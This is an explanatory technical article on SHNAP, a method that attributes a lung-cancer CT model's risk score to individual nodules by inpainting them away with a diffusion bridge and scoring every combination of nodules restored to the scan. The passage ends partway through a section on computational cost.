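# Shapley attribution of medical scan classifiers by removing and reinserting lesions with inpainting

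## The question the method answers and how it proceeds

Removal-based lesion attribution explains the score that a computer model gives a medical scan. An analyst erases the visible lesions from the scan, fills the gaps with generated healthy tissue, then puts the lesions back in every possible combination and records the model's score each time. From these scores, the analyst calculates how much each lesion contributed to the original score. Little in the procedure is specific to one organ, but the fullest version so far is for lung cancer. *Auditing Sybil* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2026) describes this version and calls it SHNAP.

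Suppose a patient's chest scan shows one large spot at the top of the right lung and two small ones close together in the left. A model processes the whole scan and returns a single number, a 30% risk of lung cancer. A doctor deciding whether and where to take a tissue sample would like to know which spot produced the 30%. It may come mostly from the large spot or from the small pair. It may also come from none of them, because decades of smoking change how lungs look even where there are no spots.

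### Scans, nodules and scores

Computed tomography (CT) combines X-ray measurements from many angles into a three-dimensional image made of voxels, or 3D pixels. Low-dose CT does this with less radiation, so doctors can offer it to people without symptoms. The US National Lung Screening Trial (NLST) assigned 26,722 people aged 55 to 74 with long smoking histories to three yearly low-dose scans. That trial and the Dutch-Belgian NELSON trial found that such screening lowers deaths from lung cancer (Gaur, Vitale and colleagues, 2025, *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*). About 26.4 million US adults now qualify for screening, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie (*New dataset maps LDCT lung cancer screening eligibility*, 2026).

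Radiologists search these scans for nodules, small rounded spots in the lung that are usually benign but can be malignant. LUNA25, a curated set of 4,069 NLST scans, lists 5,608 benign nodules and 555 malignant ones.

A classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to tell classes of input apart, here the scans of people who went on to develop lung cancer and the scans of people who did not. It computes a score called the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds, and converts it to a probability. A probability of 20% means odds of one to four and a logit of about −1.4, while a probability of 50% means even odds and a logit of 0. Logits make contributions easier to compare because doubling the odds always adds about 0.7 to the logit, whether the patient's probability rises from 2% to 4% or from 50% to 67%. On the probability scale, the second increase is more than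 eight times larger than the first.

A mask is the set of voxels marked as belonging to one lesion. An attribution assigns part of a model's output to part of its input. It describes the model, so it can be correct even when the model is wrong about the patient. A counterfactual answers a what-if question, in this case what score the model would have given the same scan without one nodule. Hospitals don't have a second scan of the same patient from the same day without the nodule, so the method has to create one.

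### Sybil

*Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* distinguishes three jobs that AI tools do in lung screening: finding nodules, judging whether a given nodule is malignant, and predicting cancer risk from the entire scan. When a tool judges individual nodules, there is little doubt about which nodule a score refers to. One such model, which Venkadesh and colleagues published in 2021, takes a small block of the scan around each nodule and scores it separately. Gaur and colleagues had to use the highest nodule score as the score for the whole scan.

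Mikhael, Wohlwend and colleagues (2023) designed Sybil to estimate a person's lung cancer risk over six years from one low-dose CT, without clinical data or a radiologist's annotations. Sybil predicts from the entire scan and does not score individual nodules. It was trained on NLST scans. Gaur and colleagues report 26,182 training scans, while Sobieski and colleagues report over 28,000.

Sybil first passes a scan through a 3D ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network that turns the volume into a grid of numerical features, each describing one part of the chest. Two branches then condense the grid. The max-pooling branch keeps only the strongest response to each feature. The attention branch weights slices and regions by their relevance to the prediction, and the developers trained those weights to agree with the cancerous areas that experts had marked. A final layer combines the two branches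 to produce a base risk and an increment for each of the six years. No increment is negative, so the cumulative risk never decreases. The developers trained the network five times, and the published model averages the five predictions, then calibrates the average so that predicted risks match observed frequencies.

AuntMinnie's *Open-source DL model does well for identifying lung cancer risk* gives Sybil's predictions for a real patient, a 54-year-old heavy smoker with a 1.5 cm nodule in the right lower lobe. The model put his lung cancer risk at 13.1% for one year and 20.2% for two years, rising to 31.2% for six.

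Sobieski and colleagues explain the logit of Sybil's base risk rather than explaining each of the six yearly risks separately, mainly because the base risk correlates strongly with the yearly outputs. In their collection of 243 scans, the correlation ranged from 0.90 for the first year to 0.97 for the sixth. They also point out that Sybil is less accurate in the later years, but this fits the choice a little poorly because the base risk tracks the first year least closely. A correlation across patients also does not guarantee that a particular nodule weighs the same in the one-year risk as in the base risk. The shortcut seems reasonable with correlations this high, although a doctor would see the six yearly risks and not the base risk being explained.

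Sybil's performance is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model ranks a random patient who develops cancer above a random patient who does not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The developers reported one-year AUCs of 0.92 on NLST scans they had held back, 0.86 at Massachusetts General Hospital and 0.94 at Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan. Later tests on screening populations mostly gave similar results. Behrman (2025), in *Sybil AI Model Demonstrates Strong Performance in Predicting Lung Cancer Risk*, reported that the AUC fell from 0.94 at one year to 0.79 at six in a Chicago programme where 62% of participants were Black. Results by sex are less settled. Gaur and colleagues measured 0.88 for women and 0.81 for men using Sybil's one-year score, whereas Simon, Mikhael and colleagues (2023), in *Role of sex in lung cancer risk prediction*,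 found no difference at one year and a gap only at six years.

Sybil does much worse among hospital patients who all have persistent nodules. Li, Salehjahromi and colleagues (2025), in *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules*, obtained a one-year AUC of 0.666. Many of their scans used contrast dye, which Sybil's training scans did not, but excluding those patients raised the AUC only to 0.678. Sybil probably does worse partly because the presence of a nodule is of little use for predicting cancer when every patient has one.

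The most recent account of Sybil's status is CHEST Physician's *AI tools like Sybil poised to improve lung cancer screening, risk prediction*. It reports that 25 hospitals in 11 countries have deployed Sybil, researchers have validated it on more than 120,000 scans, and a consortium is planning two prospective trials, but Sybil "remains a research tool". Sybil has still had far more testing than most of its competitors. AJMC's *Lung Cancer Risk Models Are Multiplying Faster Than They Can Be Validated* (2026) reports on a review that found 91 new models, few of them with any external validation.

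All of these studies compare the score with what later happened to the patient. The AUC would be the same whether the score depended on the tumour or on something that tends to accompany tumours, and there are signs that Sybil can use both. In *External Testing of a Deep Learning Model for Lung Cancer Risk*, Lee, Chae and colleagues (2025) tested Sybil on 18,057 people at an Asian health-checkup centre and separated cancers already visible on the first scan from those that appeared later. Among people who had smoked little or never, the AUC was 0.89 for visible cancers and 0.56 for future ones, as expected if the predictions depended mostly on visible lesions. Among heavy smokers it was still 0.70 for future cancers, so something besides a visible tumour must have been informative. Gaur and colleagues note that Sybil's developers had shown it could classify a person's sex, height, weight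 and smoking status from the scan. We therefore cannot determine from accuracy figures how much of one patient's score comes from the nodules.

### Why heatmaps and single occlusions fall short

The usual way to explain an image classifier's output is a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the regions that most influenced the output or received most of the attention. Most work on explaining medical image models has applied general-purpose techniques like this. For the 54-year-old smoker, Sybil's attention map centres on the nodule in the right lower lobe. Two years later the nodule had grown to 2 cm and doctors diagnosed adenocarcinoma, a common type of lung cancer. The map shows only where the model's attention lies, however convincing it looks as an explanation. It would be compatible with a one-year risk of either 12% or 1% without the nodule.

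Sybil's attention maps require some extra caution. The developers trained the attention to focus on marked cancers, so a map centred on a nodule partly reflects that training. The map also omits the max-pooling branch, which contributes to the score.

Occlusion measures a nodule's effect on the risk score. The analyst covers the nodule with a uniform patch, scores the scan again and takes the difference. One problem is that a flat grey block inside a lung resembles nothing in the training data, so the classifier may be responding to the block. Another is that covering nodules one at a time can miss their joint effect, even with a perfect patch. Suppose that either of the two small nodules in the invented patient's left lung is enough to hold the risk at 30%, and that removing both would lower it to 10%. Covering either one alone leaves the risk at 30%, so occlusion gives each nodule an effect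 of zero, although together they account for 20 percentage points. This is a realistic concern for Sybil because one of its branches keeps only the strongest response to a feature, and so will not register the loss of the weaker of two similar nodules.

Occlusion can also err in the opposite direction. If the risk is 30% when both nodules are present and 10% otherwise, covering either one lowers the risk by 20 percentage points, so occlusion counts the same 20 points twice. Telling these cases apart requires testing the classifier on the scan with both nodules removed.

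Other methods solve part of the problem. Visual counterfactual explanations use a generative model to change an image slightly until the prediction changes. The altered images look realistic, but the method does not isolate what each structure contributed. Methods from game theory can measure how features act together, but they usually rely on giving the classifier images unlike any real one. Sobieski and colleagues aimed to measure joint effects using realistic images. They made the problem smaller by using nodules as the units of explanation, since a patient has only a handful of them and a scan has millions of voxels.

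### The four steps

SHNAP stands for SHapley Nodule Attribution Profiles. Bartlomiej Sobieski, Jakub Grzywaczewski and Karol Dobiczek share first authorship, and their co-authors work at institutions including the University of Warsaw, the Medical University of Warsaw and Harvard Medical School. They released the work in February 2026 and published it at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul.

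The procedure needs a scan, a classifier and a list of nodules with a mask for each. It uses only the classifier's inputs and outputs, so it would also work on a commercial product whose internals are secret. It does not find nodules itself, so if the list omits one, that nodule stays in every version of the scan and its effect counts as part of the background.

1. Remove each lesion. For every nodule on the list, a generative model discards the voxels inside the mask and fills the hole with healthy-looking tissue that fits the surroundings, an operation known as inpainting. SHNAP does this with a diffusion bridge, a model that turns a damaged image into a complete one in small steps. The invented patient needs three fillings. With all three in place, the result is the nodule-free scan.

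2. Recompose the scan for each coalition. A coalition, in a term borrowed from game theory, is the subset of nodules that a given version keeps. A program starts from the nodule-free scan and pastes the original voxels of those nodules back into their masks. Three nodules make eight coalitions: none of them, each one alone, each of the three pairs, and all three together, which restores the original scan. Everything outside the masks is identical in all eight. The set includes scans without either of the two small nodules, the case that one-at-a-time occlusion never tests.

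3. Score each version. The classifier processes the eight scans one after another, exactly as it would process any patient's scan, and returns a logit for each. Nobody retrains or adjusts it in between.

4. Divide the change. The logit of the nodule-free scan is the baseline term, the part of the score that the rest of the image accounts for. The gap between the baseline and the logit of the original scan is what the nodules contributed together. Shapley values, a rule for sharing out a joint result, split that gap by averaging each nodule's effect over all the orders in which one could add the nodules. SHNAP also reports pairwise interactions, the part of two nodules' joint effect that their separate effects do not account for.

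Seven of the eight scans contain generated tissue. If the classifier responded to traces of the inpainting, step four would attribute that response to a nodule, so the accuracy of the attributions depends heavily on how well the first step works.

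## Removing a lesion by inpainting

### Why the fill matters

Besides looking odd to the classifier, as a flat grey patch does, a poor fill can leave evidence of the lesion behind.

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) measured how much evidence of a bird different fills leave in a photograph. They used a segmentation model to outline the bird in each of 1,000 photos, filled the outlined area in four ways and ran a standard classifier on the results. The classifier identified the bird correctly in 92.3% of the original photos, 26.4% after blurring, 13.3% after greying out, 8.9% after inpainting and 4.4% after filling with random noise. A blurred or grey bird keeps its silhouette, which is often enough to identify it. Inpainting removes the silhouette as well, and the remaining correct identifications may come from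 backgrounds that tend to appear with particular birds.

Noise did best by this count, but a classifier can also fail on an image because the image is strange. In another of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, a grey patch over part of a freight car lowered the classifier's probability for "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out pieces of the background lowered it to 0.003, although the car was still there. The larger drop probably occurred because the classifier had not been trained on images like that, rather than because the background mattered more than the car.

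Generative models can also produce unrealistic fills. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) compared fills using the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far the statistics of edited images' features, as computed by a neural network, are from those of real images. Lower is better. Filling image segments with their average colour gave an FID of 30.5. An inpainter from the DeepFill family, which Agarwal and Nguyen had also used, gave 56.5, and the newer LaMa gave 6.7.

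Sobieski and colleagues tried simple fills on their own collection of 243 chest scans. They replaced nodules with one of four constants: the average of the whole sample, the average outside the mask, the median, or a fixed value for lung tissue. On average, the attributions varied orders of magnitude more between these constants than between five runs of the generative fill. The comparison is slightly unfair, since four different fills should disagree more than repeated runs of the same one, but an attribution that depends on the analyst's choice of constant is still of little use.

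### How the diffusion bridge works

To train an ordinary diffusion model, a program mixes real images with increasing amounts of random noise, and a neural network learns to estimate the original image from the noisy version. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network's estimates to remove it in small steps.

Inpainting is easier than generating an image from pure noise because most of the image is already known. A diffusion bridge uses this by running between a complete image and a damaged version of it, so generation starts from the damaged image. SHNAP uses a bridge from *System-Embedded Diffusion Bridge Models* (Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues, 2025). Earlier bridges add noise to the whole image, including the pixels that need no repair. The system-embedded bridge builds the mask into its equations, so only the masked part changes.

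The equations treat the damaged image as a measurement, y = Ax. Here x is the list of all voxel values in the complete image, and A is a matrix that describes what the measurement preserves. For inpainting, A has a 1 on its diagonal for every known voxel, a 0 for every masked voxel and zeros everywhere else. Nobody can invert A, because the masked values are lost, but every matrix has a pseudoinverse A⁺ that undoes as much as possible. With I as the identity matrix, which leaves every value unchanged, any image splits into two parts:

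x = A⁺Ax + (I − A⁺A)x

The first term is the range-space part, which the measurement preserves, and the second is the null-space part, which it loses. For a mask, A⁺A is A, so the first part is the scan with zeros in the hole and the second is the content of the hole with zeros around it. The notation is general because the same bridge can sharpen low-resolution photos or reconstruct CT and MRI images, where the split is less obvious.

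The forward process erases the second part while time t runs from 0 to 1:

xₜ = A⁺Ax₀ + αₜ(I − A⁺A)x₀ + √βₜ(I − A⁺A)ε

Here x₀ is the complete scan, ε is a list of random draws from a standard normal distribution, αₜ is the fraction of the hidden content that remains, and βₜ is the variance of the added noise. The first term does not depend on t, so the known voxels keep their values throughout.

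Sobieski and colleagues chose a variant called the Schrödinger bridge for SHNAP. Let s be the noise variance that the process has supplied up to time t, and r the variance it will supply between t and 1. Then αₜ = r/(s + r) and βₜ = sr/(s + r). At t = 0, s is zero, so α is 1 and β is 0, which gives the original scan. At t = 1, r is zero, so both are 0 and the hole is empty. The noise is strongest in between. (One equation in the main text of the bridge paper has βₜ without the square root. The appendix and the training algorithm include it, and they are right, since βₜ is a variance.)

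The SHNAP paper uses the letter A both for the masking operator, which has ones at the voxels to keep, and for the nodule mask, which is the set of voxels to erase. Putting a nodule mask with ones on the nodule into the formula above would keep the nodule and erase the rest of the chest.

### A four-voxel example

Suppose a scan is a row of four voxels, x₀ = (−0.7, 0.2, 0.4, −0.6), on a brightness scale where healthy lung is about −0.7 and a solid nodule is above zero. The nodule occupies the two middle voxels, so the diagonal of A is (1, 0, 0, 1). The range-space part of x₀ is (−0.7, 0, 0, −0.6) and the null-space part is (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0).

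Suppose noise is added at a constant rate with a total variance of 0.04. Then αₜ = 1 − t and βₜ = 0.04t(1 − t). Halfway through, α is 0.5 and √β is 0.1. If the random draws for the middle voxels are 1.2 and −0.5, their values become 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.22 and 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15. The table shows the row's values through to the end, using the same two draws each time to keep the arithmetic short.

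| Time t | α | √β | Four voxels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.7, 0.20, 0.40, −0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 | −0.7, 0.22, 0.15, −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.06 | −0.7, 0.09, 0.01, −0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.7, 0, 0, −0.6 |

The same formula produces the training examples. In the bridge paper's algorithm, a program picks a complete image and a random time, computes the partly erased image and gives it to the network. The network estimates the complete image, and the program adjusts the network to reduce the average absolute error. The program repeats this with many images and times until the network can make a reasonable estimate from any stage of erasure.

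Removal then runs backwards from the empty hole. Suppose the network receives (−0.7, 0, 0, −0.6) and estimates that the middle voxels should be −0.68 and −0.66. With two steps, the program would first move them halfway there, to −0.34 and −0.33, and add a little fresh noise, giving perhaps −0.31 and −0.37. The network makes a second estimate from this clearer starting point, perhaps −0.69 and −0.64, and the last step adopts it. The row is now (−0.7, −0.69, −0.64, −0.6), which looks like lung. SHNAP takes 100 steps instead of two, so early estimates of coarse structure can guide later estimates of fine detail. Because of the fresh noise, a second run would give a slightly different fill.

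If the two middle voxels had been healthy at the start, the state at t = 1 would have been the same. Sobieski and colleagues support this with Sergio Verdú's 2009 theorem that two distributions of images never become easier to tell apart as the same diffusion process acts on both. For removal, the example is nearly enough on its own, since an empty hole contains no information about what filled it. However, the theorem guarantees only that the old content is gone, not that the new content will be healthy.

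### Training and reconstruction scores

A full chest CT is too large for this procedure, so Sobieski and colleagues trained the network on cubes of 64 × 64 × 64 voxels. They first resampled the scans to voxels of 1 × 1 × 2 mm, so each cube covers about 6.4 × 6.4 × 12.8 cm. The network has 76 million parameters, and training it on the NLST scans took about 1,600 hours of computing on Nvidia A100 processors. Each removal takes 100 evaluations of the network, so the invented patient with three nodules needs 300, plus the eight runs of Sybil.

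The training masks are random blobs. A program scatters four to seven points in the cube, adds up each voxel's distances to them and masks the voxels with the smallest totals, up to 40% of the cube. Because this doesn't require anyone to mark nodules, Sobieski and colleagues could train on the whole NLST training set. They say earlier methods need annotated nodules and so can use only small collections.

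The results in the bridge paper give little evidence of how well the bridge would work on lungs. Sobieski and colleagues tested the 2025 bridge only on two-dimensional images and left three dimensions for later work. Their inpainting test used photographs of faces, where the bridge's FID of 4.63 was almost the same as its closest competitor's 4.68.

In the SHNAP paper, Sobieski and colleagues masked 3,226 CT samples with random blobs, filled in the masked areas and compared the results with the original tissue. The four competing fills were a constant average, random noise and the outputs of MAISIv2 and Lung-DDPM, two existing generators of synthetic CT scans. Errors are in Hounsfield units (HU), the density scale of CT, on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. Root mean square error (RMSE) penalises large misses heavily, and MAE is the mean absolute error. The structural similarity index (SSIM)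 compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and is 1 for identical images.

| Fill | FID (lower is better) | RMSE in HU (lower is better) | MAE in HU (lower is better) | SSIM (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion bridge | 0.042 | 124.5 | 65.8 | 0.597 |
| MAISIv2 | 0.489 | 278.7 | 147.3 | 0.678 |
| Lung-DDPM | 14.373 | 439.5 | 235.6 | 0.661 |
| Constant average | 5.055 | 445.6 | 379.3 | 0.294 |
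| Random noise | 17.613 | 519.6 | 424.1 | 0.040 |

The bridge has by far the lowest FID and less than half of MAISIv2's error in Hounsfield units (HU), but it scores lower than both generators on SSIM. This may be because SSIM penalizes a uniform shift in density less than the HU errors do. A fill with the right pattern of vessels but the wrong density could then have a good SSIM and a large HU error. Density probably matters more for attribution, because a classifier could classify an overly dense patch as a lesion. Still, the SSIM result is a reason not to describe the bridge as better in every respect.

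The comparison also favours the bridge because Sobieski and colleagues had trained it for this task, with this kind of mask and scan. They adapted the two generators to inpainting with RePaint, which lets an ordinary diffusion model fill a hole by putting the known pixels back at every step. This adaptation probably did not suit Lung-DDPM, which had a worse FID than filling the hole with a constant value. The table is good evidence that the bridge fills holes well, but weaker evidence that bridges are better than other diffusion models trained for the same task.

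An average error of 66 HU matters more for faint lesions than for solid ones. Healthy lung is around −850 HU and solid tissue is a little above 0, so the error is under a tenth of a solid nodule's contrast with the lung. Some early cancers appear as ground glass, a haze only slightly denser than the lung around it. *Do 3D CT Vision-language Models See the Nodule?* (Koser, Kirscher and colleagues, 2026) uses −700 HU for its faintest artificial nodules of this type. Their contrast with the lung is about 150 HU, and the error is nearly half of that. The error may be lower inside a small hole, because the average comes from blobs that are mostly much bigger than a nodule. However, Sobieski and colleagues report that the bridge struggles with rare, unusually large nodules, which they think training on larger volumes would fix.

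A more basic problem with using these scores as evidence for removal is that they measure how well a fill reproduces the original tissue. If a blob covered a nodule, a model that redrew the nodule would score better than one that replaced it with healthy lung. Removal requires the healthy replacement, but there is no scan of the same patient without the nodule to compare it with.

### Does the network fill in healthy tissue?

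The network trained on ordinary screening scans, including their nodules, and its input doesn't specify that it should produce healthy tissue. Sobieski and colleagues argue that it will do so anyway and effectively serves as a model of healthy tissue, because nodules rarely exceed 0.1% of lung volume and so nearly everything it learned to fill in was something other than nodule. In a lung volume of five litres, 0.1% is 5 ml, the volume of a sphere about 21 mm across. An 8 mm nodule takes up only about 0.005%.

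The inpainting network bases its fill on what surrounds the hole, so the chance that it paints a nodule depends on how often similar surroundings contain one. If fewer than one in 1,000 lung voxels belong to a nodule, the network is very unlikely to paint one in a randomly placed hole whose surroundings offer no clue. But every hole in SHNAP is where a nodule was, so that low rate may not apply.

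Even though nodules are rare, a visible part of one can make it much more likely that a nodule belongs in the hole. Suppose the chance is initially 0.1%, but the mask is slightly too small and leaves a dense rim visible. If such a rim appears around 90% of badly masked nodules and only 0.1% of holes in healthy lung (both invented rates, like the initial 0.1%), it is 900 times more common around nodules. Seeing the rim then raises the odds from 1:999 to about 0.9:1, a probability of 47%.

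Training may even teach the network to complete partly visible nodules. Nodules are small but common in these scans, with about three listed for every two scans in LUNA25. A random blob will sometimes cover only part of a nodule, and the network then gets a lower error by completing the nodule.

Clues to a nodule can remain outside even a perfectly drawn mask. Some cancers have fine strands that spread into the surrounding lung or pull on its lining, and a vessel may lead into the hole. The bridge could continue these structures as scar or vessel, or it could redraw the nodule. How often it does each has to be measured and cannot be settled by the volume argument. In Sobieski and colleagues' blinded test, two radiologists could not reliably tell fills from real tissue, but this is only partial evidence that the nodule is gone, because a convincingly redrawn nodule would also look real.

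### Leftover edges and the size of the mask

Lindl and colleagues demonstrated the problem on photographs. They were improving LIME, a method that explains a classifier by switching off random combinations of image segments and fitting a linear model to the classifier's scores. In one photo, the segment to remove contained three rose hips, but its outline missed a little of their edges. LaMa used the remains to paint the rose hips back in. When the researchers enlarged the mask to cover the edges, LaMa filled the area with background. In other examples, the classifier remained confident about the object when the mask fitted tightly, but its confidence dropped sharply when they enlarged the mask by 8 pixels.

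Agarwal and Nguyen found an extreme version of this. When they left only the bird visible, their inpainter filled the background with feathers and beaks. An inpainter extends the visible part of the image, so it can fill a masked area with healthy lung, but it may draw more tumour if the tumour's edge is left unmasked.

A larger margin is not always better. Lindl and colleagues scored explanations of 100 images by whether the classifier could still recognise the object from a small crop around the regions marked as important. The average score, where lower is better, was −1.77 with no margin, −1.82 with 3 pixels, −1.73 with 5 and −1.69 with 8. These differences are small compared with the spread between images, and with the older DeepFill inpainter the best average came at 8 pixels instead of 3. The experiment therefore supports checking the margin for each inpainter rather than copying one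 from these results. Lindl and colleagues also warn that enlarged masks overlap neighbouring regions, which can make the explanation less coherent.

The LUNA25 dataset gives the coordinates of each nodule's centre but not its outline, so Sobieski and colleagues used spheres as masks, an approach they call naive. For their own 243 scans, they had detailed masks from two radiologists.

Few nodules are spheres. One shaped like a rugby ball might be 16 mm long and 10 mm wide. A spherical mask 12 mm across has a slightly larger volume than this nodule, yet it leaves about 15% of the nodule uncovered at the ends, some 64 voxels at the bridge's resolution. A 16 mm sphere would cover the whole nodule, but about 60% of the mask would be healthy tissue. Near the edge of the lung, a sphere that size would also cut into the chest wall.

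If the sphere is too large, the fill replaces vessels and other normal structures, and any effect they had on the score is attributed to the nodule. If it is too small, the ends of the nodule outside it stay in every version of the scan, and their effect is counted as background. The bridge may also redraw the missing middle, leaving a nodule in the scan that is meant to have none. The nodule's contribution then comes out close to zero, as it would if the classifier ignored the nodule, so it is worth checking the filled scan before attributing a near-zero result on LUNA25 to Sybil.

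Koser and colleagues tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about a scan, by removing each nodule from chest CT scans along with a 1.5 mm margin of surrounding tissue. This margin more than doubles the volume of the mask for a round 10 mm nodule and quadruples it for a 5 mm one. The researchers filled the gap with nodule-free lung copied from elsewhere in the same scan, rather than with a generative model, and left the chest wall intact. Because the content of the copied patch does not depend on its surroundings, it cannot redraw the nodule, but vessels may not line up at its edges. To check for such effects, they made an edit of the same shape at a site without a nodule, and it changed no model's AUC by more than 0.02.

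Their results also show why the effects of mask quality are hard to separate from a model's behaviour. Removing the nodules lowered the AUC of one model, NV-Reason-CT, from 0.88 to 0.60 on scans where radiologists had drawn the masks. On a second collection with automatic masks, the AUC fell only from 0.93 to 0.82. The drop may have been smaller because the automatic masks missed parts of nodules, and Koser and colleagues list incomplete masks among their limitations. But NV-Reason-CT had trained on data from the second collection and may have learned to use other signs of disease there, which could also explain the smaller drop.

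In SHNAP, a margin would be easy to add for an isolated nodule but harder for two that nearly touch, like the small pair in the invented patient's left lung, because their enlarged masks could overlap. A voxel in the overlap would belong to both masks, so the program could not restore one nodule completely without restoring part of the other.

### Training on healthy images only

Another solution is to keep lesions out of the training data. Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, trained a diffusion model only on mammograms in BI-RADS category 1, which radiologists use when there is nothing to report. They left out category 2, which covers harmless findings, so that the model would not learn anything that looked like a lesion. They then filled lesions using RePaint, which at each denoising step takes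 the area outside the mask from the original mammogram, with noise added to match that step, and the area inside from the model.

Garcia and colleagues trained their inpainting model on healthy images and masked the whole rectangle that an annotator had drawn around each lesion. The rectangle usually covers the lesion's edges and some surrounding tissue, but this leaves a larger area for the model to fill in. Six radiologists rated 100 of the edited mammograms for realism, and the ratings fell as the lesions got larger. In a separate blind test, a radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated 70 edited and 30 real healthy mammograms. The edited regions looked somewhat less healthy than the real ones, although most ratings for both were 3 or 4 out of 5.

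The study also shows how much untouched pixels can improve a realism score. The FID was 10.1 for whole mammograms and 37.7 for the edited patches alone. Sobieski and colleagues calculated FID on slices containing a masked region, so real tissue around the hole also contributed to their scores. This doesn't change the ranking in their table much, since every method had the same advantage, but it makes the bridge's 0.042 less impressive than it looks.

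Garcia and colleagues wanted extra training images for cancer detectors and did not calculate attributions. With 1,410 edited mammograms added as healthy examples, four classifiers detected a larger share of abnormal mammograms, with gains of 0.6 to 4.6 percentage points, but three of them also produced more false alarms. With the false-alarm rate held at 20%, the gains were 0.6 to 1.3 points. Garcia and colleagues chose not to compare a classifier's predictions before and after removal, arguing that such pairs provide only limited information about what the classifier has learned. SHNAP depends on this comparison, so the mammography results support its first step but not the rest of the method.

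For lung screening, training only on healthy lungs means extra work to find scans without nodules. The resulting model might also fill a hole in a smoker's damaged lung with tissue healthier than its surroundings. The change in the classifier's score would then reflect the healthier tissue as well as the missing nodule. SHNAP's bridge was trained on screening participants, so it is more likely to match the tissue around the hole. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the screening scans and exclude only the cubes in which a radiologist or a detection program has found a nodule.

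*MSRepaint* (2025) fills multiple sclerosis lesions in brain MRI. Its network receives a mask of the area to repaint and a map of where lesions should appear in the result. If the map is all zeros, the network fills the area with healthy-looking tissue. SHNAP's bridge has no such map as input, and adding one would require scans with marked nodules, which its training method was meant to avoid.

In *Generating healthy counterfactuals with denoising diffusion bridge models*, Lawry Aguila, Liu and colleagues (2025) added artificial lesions to roughly healthy brain scans and trained a diffusion bridge model to recover the originals. Because the original scan is known, the training explicitly rewards removing the lesion, and the researchers can test whether the healthy anatomy is preserved. They then measured how well the differences between real stroke scans and their generated healthy versions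 matched outlines drawn by experts. The bridge had a Dice score of 0.48, where 1 is perfect overlap, and the best of three competing methods had 0.26. But the bridge works without a mask and can alter any part of the image, whereas attribution needs everything outside the lesion to stay the same.

The artificial lesions could be used to test SHNAP's bridge even if its training stayed the same. An analyst could insert a nodule into healthy lung, leave part of its edge outside the mask, and check whether the bridge restores the healthy tissue or redraws the nodule. For real patients, running a nodule detector on the filled scan would catch the most obvious failures before Sybil scores the scan.

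## Recomposing the scan for every combination of lesions

Once every nodule has a fill, SHNAP only has to copy voxels and run Sybil. Sobieski and colleagues give the whole procedure in 14 lines of pseudocode (Algorithm 1).

### Algorithm 1 line by line

- Lines 1 and 2 name the inputs and outputs.
- Lines 3 to 6 go through the nodules one at a time. Line 4 takes the original scan and erases the current nodule, and line 5 runs the bridge to make a patch for the hole.
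- Line 7 pastes all the patches into the original scan to make the nodule-free scan.
- Line 8 runs Sybil on the nodule-free scan and starts a dataset of coalitions and their logits.
- Lines 9 to 12 go through every subset S of the nodules. Line 10 puts the nodules in S back into the nodule-free scan, and line 11 adds the resulting logit to the dataset.
- Lines 13 and 14 calculate the effects and interactions from the dataset and return them with the baseline.

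The subsets in line 9 include the empty set, so a program that followed the pseudocode literally would score the nodule-free scan twice, wasting one run of Sybil without changing the result. Line 4 has more serious consequences because it always starts from the original scan, so all the other nodules are still in place while the bridge fills one hole.

Sobieski and colleagues do not define the "Recompose" function in lines 7 and 10, apart from calling the operation linear recomposition. The simplest formula that fits is

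xₛ = x + Σ mᵢ(pᵢ − x), summed over every nodule i that is not in S

Here x is the original scan, pᵢ is the scan with nodule i inpainted, and mᵢ is 1 inside the mask of nodule i and 0 elsewhere. Outside the masks of the removed nodules, the sum is zero, so the voxels keep their original values. Inside the mask of a removed nodule, the two copies of x cancel, leaving the inpainted values.

For example, a row of five voxels, (−0.7, 0.3, −0.4, 0.1, −0.7), might have one nodule at the second voxel and another at the fourth. If the bridge fills those two voxels with −0.5 and −0.55, the nodule-free row is (−0.7, −0.5, −0.4, −0.55, −0.7). Keeping only the first nodule gives (−0.7, 0.3, −0.4, −0.55, −0.7).

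In the invented patient, L is the large nodule in the right lung, and P and Q are the two small nodules in the left lung. The eight scans are as follows.

| Nodules kept | Inside L's mask | Inside P's mask | Inside Q's mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fill | Fill | Fill |
| L | Original | Fill | Fill |
| P | Fill | Original | Fill |
| Q | Fill | Fill | Original |
| L and P | Original | Original | Fill |
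| L and Q | Original | Fill | Original |
| P and Q | Fill | Original | Original |
| L, P and Q | Original | Original | Original |

All four scans without L use the same fill for L, and the same holds for P and Q. Two scans that differ only in whether they contain L are therefore identical outside L's mask, so any difference in their logits comes from the voxels inside it. A fresh fill for every coalition would add noise to this comparison, because the scans would also differ randomly elsewhere. But reusing a fill means its errors never average out. If the fill for L happens to contain a dense spot that raises the logit by 0.2, the spot is in every scan without L, and L's contribution comes out about 0.2 too low.

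### What the shortcut saves

Each of the N nodules is missing from half of the 2ᴺ coalitions, so making a fresh fill every time would take N × 2ᴺ⁻¹ runs of the bridge. Reusing the patches takes N runs. The classifier runs 2ᴺ times in both cases.

| Lesions | Bridge runs, patches reused | Bridge runs, fresh fills | Classifier runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 80 | 32 |
| 10 | 10 | 5,120 | 1,024 |
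| 20 | 20 | 10,485,760 | 1,048,576 |

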